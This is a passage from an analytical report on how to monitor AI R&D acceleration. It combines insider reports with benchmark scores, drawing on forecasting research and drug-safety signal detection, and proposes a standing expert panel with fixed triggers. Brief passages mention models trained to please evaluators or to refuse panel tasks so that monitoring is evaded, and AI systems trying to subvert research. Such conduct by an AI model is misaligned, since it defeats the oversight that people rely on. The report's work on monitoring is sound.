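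The first reason to discount insiders' accounts is financial. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a planned sale of about 801 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the first filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. A company with that plan and shares to sell benefits if investors believe AI has begun to improve AI.

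Anthropic also had a reason to understate capability in its safety reports, where crossing the threshold brings extra obligations. The wording of the staff survey favoured a finding of low capability, and the public version of the August report left out the company's doubts. Insiders therefore don't always exaggerate, and a statement deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interest. The private August report is more credible than either the productivity polls or the public version, because Anthropic had little to gain by telling its evaluator that it might already have crossed its own threshold.

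The better reason to doubt the staff reports was their vagueness. The claim that "research is going much faster" leaves unclear which measure has changed, and since when. Employees had also been reporting large gains since at least Opus 4.5, and METR's trial had already shown that such reports prove little. Outsiders were right not to infer a pace of progress from the claimed fourfold or twelvefold gains.

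They had less excuse by late September, because Anthropic had published a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That figure was specific enough to compare with Greenblatt's forecast, and it fell within METR's later interval. METR's result only partly confirms Anthropic's, since METR worked largely from Anthropic's index and records. But METR chose its own methods, saw data the company had not selected for publication, and arrived at a slightly higher figure.

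Insiders also did well in a broader comparison. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) were furthest off. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

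This is a good reason not to dismiss company leaders as salespeople, but it is weaker evidence that they have special insight, because anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate during 18 months of rapid progress. Leaders also see their own sales and unreleased models, and can partly bring about what they predict. None of that helps them judge how large a speed-up AI has caused, which Anthropic's own staff disagreed about.

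Both readings are therefore partly right. Insiders noticed a real change before outsiders could measure it, and a sharp rise in their reports during 2026 was a good reason to demand access to the data. But it did not justify accepting their figures, let alone letting 16 of them decide that a danger was remote using a survey whose lowest option was "<50%".

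## Procedures for combining reports with benchmark scores

Anthropic's survey asked 16 people for an overall verdict, which is the part of an assessment that experts usually do worst. Research in medicine, business and drug safety suggests asking experts for specific observations instead, and combining them with test scores by a rule fixed in advance. With plausible error rates, a jump reported by a good panel of users would justify action if the benchmarks were saturated, but not if a benchmark index with room to rise showed no jump.

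### Experts as observers

In a 1966 review of research on prediction, the psychologist Jack Sawyer distinguished collecting information from combining it. He found that people are often most useful when they make the observations and a formula combines them.

In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, expert pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then incurable. They rated each biopsy on nine features and also gave an overall rating of severity. According to Dawes, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the ratings of individual features did predict survival, though Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, call the relationship modest. The pathologists had noticed signs that mattered but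 could not weigh them correctly in an overall rating.

The equivalent for AI is to ask a programmer whether the model finished the job, how often it needed correcting and whether last year's model could do the same task. Someone else can then judge from the answers whether capability has jumped.

The formula for combining the answers should be simple because there are few past jumps to fit it to. Dawes reports that fitted weights start to beat equal weights only when there are 15 to 20 past cases for each cue, so a form with five questions would need 75 to 100 known cases. In one of his studies, of 111 graduate students, equal weights on three admissions measures gave a correlation of 0.48 with professors' later ratings of the students. The correlation was 0.38 for fitted weights tested on new cases and 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings, though the committee's figure is based on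 only 23 students.

Experts can also improve a formula's forecast. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting tasks and found that combining a statistical model's forecast with a manager's always beat using either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. They recommended a mix of "50% model + 50% manager".

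Averaging works because some of the errors cancel. If the model and the manager are each typically wrong by 10 units, and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 8.7, and much of the benefit disappears.

Dawes and colleagues point out that the managers had information that the model lacked. In their view, the remedy is to add that information to the model. In their example from intensive care, doctors who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The next version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

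An equally weighted average works well for two estimates of the same quantity. If a model is two months ahead of the trend on an index and eight months ahead in a panel's estimate, the average is five months. But people are poor at judging the size of a jump in AI, so a monitor should average in their estimates only after checking them against later measurements. A yes-or-no report that something new has happened needs a different method.

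### How drug regulators use case reports

Drug regulators face much the same problem as AI monitors. A clinical trial is a fixed test that can miss a rare harm, and the first sign of that harm may be a doctor's report about one patient. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that such reports are sometimes the only evidence of a rare reaction.

Regulators treat these reports as a reason to investigate. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new link, likely enough to justify checking, between a treatment and a harmful or beneficial event.

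Statistics help regulators screen databases that are too large to read. The usual method, disproportionality analysis, compares reports about one drug with reports about all the others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 about other drugs. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4. This example easily meets one set of criteria, in *Severe cutaneous adverse reactions to anti-osteoporosis drugs*, which requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a result that would be unlikely by chance.

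Reviewers then examine the individual cases. The European Medicines Agency tells them to remove duplicates and look for consistent timing and other possible causes. A case is stronger if the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed it. Officials have 30 days to decide whether a signal needs further analysis, and a decision to go ahead does not mean that the drug caused the reaction. To establish the cause, researchers usually need a designed study that compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not. Dangers that may need urgent action follow a separate route.

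This approach worked for RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The United States licensed it in August 1998. In earlier trials of this type of vaccine, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, compared with one of 4,633 given a placebo. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and officials encouraged doctors to report side effects to a national database.

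By 7 July 1999, the database had 15 reports of the obstruction in vaccinated infants. CDC calculated in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. Only 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, so the count alone was no cause for alarm. But doctors do not report every case, and 13 of the 15 cases followed the first of the three doses. The database had received only four such reports for other vaccines in the previous eight years.

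Early data from California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. In California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. On 16 July, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine anyway. It expected better data within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

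The designed studies confirmed the danger. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes a comparison of 429 affected infants with 1,763 matched controls. Vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop the obstruction three to seven days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. CDC later estimated that it caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, which is too rare for trials of that size to detect reliably.

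Case reports are known to miss many cases. CDC estimates that about half of the RotaShield cases went unreported, a smaller share than usual. Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies of specific serious reactions and found that doctors and patients typically failed to report 85% of cases. The databases also don't show how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports alone.

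False alarms are common too, because a researcher can quickly run hundreds of comparisons and some will look alarming by chance. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) followed up 56 new signals that researchers had published, and found no study that confirmed any of them and one that found no link. The RotaShield investigation succeeded because one study, which the manufacturer had to fund as a condition of its licence, was already under way, and CDC quickly started two more. If an AI monitor collects reports but has no budget for testing them, most of its alarms will remain unresolved.

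### Combining a panel with an index

Likelihood ratios also make it possible to combine a panel's yes-or-no report with a benchmark result:

new odds = old odds × ratio for the panel × ratio for the index

Suppose the prior chance of an acceleration is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An index detects 90% of accelerations and has a false alarm rate of 38%, the average in the simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A panel of experienced users reports a jump in 60% of periods with an acceleration and 10% of periods without one. All of these figures except the 38% are assumptions.

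The last row of the table assumes that saturation has cut the index's hit rate to 45% and left its false alarm rate unchanged.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Index raises an alarm, no panel | 0.90 / 0.38 = 2.4 | 21% |
| Panel reports a jump, no index reading | 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 | 40% |
| Panel reports a jump and index raises an alarm | 6 × 2.4 = 14 | 61% |
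| Panel reports a jump, working index shows nothing | 6 × 0.10 / 0.62 = 0.97 | 10% |
| Panel reports a jump, saturated index shows nothing | 6 × 0.55 / 0.62 = 5.3 | 37% |

If the working index shows no jump, it cancels the panel's report, and the estimate falls from 40% back to the prior of 10%. If the saturated index shows no jump, the estimate falls only to 37%. Saturation might also reduce false alarms, since scores at the ceiling can't rise by mistake. If it halved them, the estimate would be 31%, still about three times the prior.

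Before monitors use benchmark scores to dismiss a report, they need to check whether the scores had room to rise. In early 2026, the scores often had no room. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) notes, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

The result depends heavily on the panel's false alarm rate, which nobody has measured. If the panel reported a jump in 30% of periods without an acceleration, its likelihood ratio would be only 2, and its report would raise the estimate from 10% to 18%. A rate that high is quite possible, because users have trouble telling an acceleration from a threshold crossing. The multiplication also assumes that the panel and the index make their mistakes independently. If panel members read the index before they report, their mistakes will tend to coincide with the index's.

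### Reports that copy one another

Reports within the panel can also depend on each other. If two users each have a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and they judge independently, two reports of a jump have a combined likelihood ratio of 6 × 6 = 36. That raises a prior probability of 10% to 80%. If the second user just repeats the first, the ratio stays at 6 and the probability rises only to 40%.

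Most cases fall in between. Suppose the second user repeats the first report 80% of the time and judges independently the other 20%. After the first report, the chance that the second user also reports a jump is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% if there was one and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% if there was not. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.12 and raises the estimate from 40% to 43%.

Even many such reports add little. If nine more people each copy the first user 80% of the time, the ten reports together have a likelihood ratio of about 17, less than half that of two independent reports. A monitor who sees hundreds of posts about a new model should therefore try to find out how many of the writers noticed the change before they read about it.

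### When to act

A probability does not settle what to do, because that also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of acting when there was no jump, and L the loss from failing to act when there was one. If the probability of a jump is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of waiting is p × L. Acting is cheaper when:

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a jump is four times as bad as acting needlessly, then L = 4C and the threshold for acting is a 20% probability of a jump. In the example, the probability after the panel's report is well above the threshold if the index is saturated or has no reading, but does not exceed it if a working index shows no jump. After an alarm from the index alone, the probability is 21%, just above the threshold. With the highest false alarm rate in the simulations, 54%, that probability would be 16%, so an index alarm is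 a weak basis for expensive action.

Each possible response has its own probability threshold. If a week of targeted testing costs a fiftieth of the loss from a missed jump, the threshold for testing is only 2%, and the panel's report would justify testing even if a working index showed no jump. Delaying a release for months costs far more and needs stronger evidence. L should include only the loss that the response would prevent, so a test has no value if its result wouldn't change anyone's plans.

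RotaShield shows how the evidence needed to stop using a vaccine can depend on circumstances. In July, a pause of a few months would do little harm because few infants would catch rotavirus before the autumn. The same evidence in midwinter would have made a weaker case for stopping. CDC attributed the later decision to stop recommending the vaccine partly to the belief that oral rehydration could prevent most severe complications in the United States. Worldwide, rotavirus killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year, so where treatment was scarce, giving up the vaccine could have caused far more deaths than it prevented.

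Estimates of C and L for AI will be rough, and reasonable people will disagree about them, which is a good reason to write them down in advance. If a company waits to estimate the cost of delay until a worrying report has come in and a release date is approaching, it has a strong incentive to estimate high.

### A panel, a form and a trigger

To apply these methods to AI, monitors should recruit a standing panel before there is anything to report, because independent observers are hard to find once a rumour has spread. Members should do work that has regular cues and quick feedback. Good candidates include maintainers who check security reports, mathematicians who check proofs and programmers whose code has to pass tests. Even an eminent research director is a worse choice if they learn only after two years whether a project was worthwhile. Each member should report only on their own kind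 of work, because skill in one task is weak evidence of skill in another.

Members would fill in the same short form every month, even if they had noticed no change. The forms would then show how many people looked for a change and found none, which drug-safety databases can't show.

| What the form asks for | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The task, and what would count as success | A standard chosen after seeing the result |
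| The model's version, settings and surrounding software | A change in the tools or in the price |
| The full transcript | A mistaken or exaggerated account |
| An earlier model's attempt at the same task | An old ability that nobody had tried |
| The number of attempts and the amount of human help | One lucky success among many failures |
| What the member had already read about the model | A copied opinion |

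The earlier model's attempt is probably the most useful item. It helps show whether the new model made the difference, much as stopping and restarting a drug helps show whether the drug caused a side effect. It would also have answered the main question about Chris Ashworth's lighting application: how long had models been able to build one? Developers withdraw old models, so the monitor would need an agreement to keep some available.

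When several members report an improvement, the monitor can arrange a blind comparison. Members give the same tasks to the old model and the new one, with the same software and settings, and judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If the models were equally good, the new one would win at least 15 of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time.

Some of the pairs should secretly consist of the same model twice, as a placebo. Anyone who finds a large improvement in one of these pairs is imagining it, so they also give a first estimate of the panel's false-alarm rate. If members reported an improvement in two of 20 identical pairs, the rate would be about 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 1% to 32%, so it would take several rounds to learn whether the panel was as good as the example assumed.

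Members should also record predictions before they try a new model, such as a 70% chance that it will complete a particular task. The monitor can then score each prediction:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Each prediction is scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, while a 50% prediction always scores 0.25. The record shows which members know what current models can do, and it prevents them from claiming later that they had expected a result. If well-calibrated members are suddenly too pessimistic about many tasks at once, this may indicate a jump, because the model has exceeded the expectations of the people who know its predecessors best. Members' reports should count equally until their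 records are long enough to justify different weights.

The monitor also needs to set a rule in advance for how to act on reports. For example, three independent reports of the same new ability within 30 days, each with a transcript and a failed attempt by an earlier model, could trigger a targeted test. The test would measure the reported ability on new tasks that are hard enough to leave room for scores to rise. These figures are illustrative, though drug regulators use a similar minimum number of cases.

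Precautions should come before the test if the ability could cause serious harm, the harm could occur before the test is finished, and the precaution is easy to reverse. For example, if panel members find that a model can break into well-defended networks, the developer could restrict it to trusted customers for two weeks while evaluators test it. Reports that a model designs better websites would give no reason to restrict it. In the most dangerous cases, one credible report may be enough, because L is so large that the threshold for acting is very low.

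### What was in use in 2026

Developers and evaluators already used several of these parts in 2026, but mostly separately.

| Part | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on testing | OpenAI has promised to let qualitative evidence alone block a launch | A fixed number of reports that triggers a test |
| Reports from staff | Anthropic has used a survey and informal polls | Regular surveys with carefully designed questions |
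| Blind comparison | Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare unnamed models | Comparisons by a standing expert panel, with identical pairs mixed in |
| Trials with and without AI | METR has run two with programmers | Trials across the full range of AI research tasks |
| Outside checks | METR has examined Anthropic's internal data, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models | Routine confidential reporting to governments |
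| Thresholds | Anthropic's policy sets one for the overall pace of progress | Thresholds that outside users' reports can trigger |

Chan and colleagues make several of the proposals in the right-hand column. They want companies to survey researchers about how much AI helps them with different tasks, and to compare safety teams with capabilities teams. In March 2026 they wrote that the questions still had to be designed and a regular schedule set. The flaws in Anthropic's February 2026 survey show that the design matters at least as much as the schedule.

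They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, possibly with figures combined across the industry. The reports could cover incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the share of research spending that goes to computing. This information would help a government judge whether AI was taking over research, but it would not show that a maintainer had begun to receive much better bug reports. A government that wanted both kinds of warning would also need an outside panel.

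Confidentiality would also reduce selective publication. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results but say they could omit weak ones. A government that receives every result can calculate a success rate, which outsiders usually can't do from company announcements.

### Gaming, hype, delay and cost

Developers have a reason to influence a panel's reports once they know the reports have consequences. A company that wants attention could train its model to impress the members, and one that wants to avoid a delay could make its model refuse the tasks members usually try. Private tasks and undisclosed membership would make both harder. Members should also have no financial interest in an AI company. Even in blind comparisons, a model trained to please people can win votes without doing better work, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o. Where possible, members should therefore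 judge results by an independent check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

Hype is a problem even if nobody cheats, because members will read about new models and some will be excited before they try them. The identical pairs measure this, and members can file their forms before seeing anyone else's. The monitor could also require a second report after a month of use, since first impressions of both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 proved unreliable.

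More panels would bring more false alarms. If six panels in different fields each had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a quarter, at least one would raise a false alarm in 47% of quarters. Loke and colleagues describe the same problem in drug safety, where researchers make many comparisons. False alarms this frequent are tolerable if each triggers only a week of testing, but not if each stops a release.

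Forms, comparisons and tests take time, and a dangerous model may spread in the meantime. But informal reporting was slow too. Linux kernel maintainers had been receiving better security reports for almost three months before any of them published figures. Monthly forms could have revealed the change within weeks. Deadlines also help, such as the 30 days European officials have to decide on a signal. Precautions taken before the test cover cases where even a month is too long.

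The panel would cost less than building benchmarks. Thirty members each spending four hours a month, at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, would cost $216,000 a year. At the same rate, timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would cost $480,000. The panel would also need staff, computing and money for the targeted tests. The main constraint would probably be the experts' time, since the people best placed to judge AI-written security reports are often already overwhelmed by them.

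### Overriding the rule

People who run a procedure like this will be tempted to overrule it. Dawes and colleagues report that when researchers gave experts a formula's answer and let them change it, the experts did worse than the formula alone in the few settings studied. In one experiment, people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them that the player whose team had finished higher won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed it.

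Dawes saw the same thing in admissions at the University of Oregon, where his department planned to reject weak applicants by formula. To test the plan, he told his colleagues that the formula was already in use, but secretly passed them some applicants who had failed it and seemed to have special strengths. His colleagues rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission, because others had the same strengths and better scores. A report about AI can likewise seem exceptional until someone compares it with the other reports.

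Evidence from economic forecasting, however, favors human adjustment. *Man vs. Model* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared model forecasts that economists had adjusted by hand with the same models' unadjusted forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions. Like the supply-chain planners who made large changes to their forecasts, the economists may have known about events that their models left out.

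A reasonable compromise is to let any senior evaluator order a test that the rule has not triggered, since a needless test does little harm, but to let nobody cancel one that it has triggered. Whoever orders an extra test would first have to write down the specific fact that the rule missed, and the monitor would record how often such tests found anything. If the same kind of fact kept proving important, the monitor could add it to the form. Dawes and colleagues recommend this use of judgement in general, urging people to "use their heads to improve their models".
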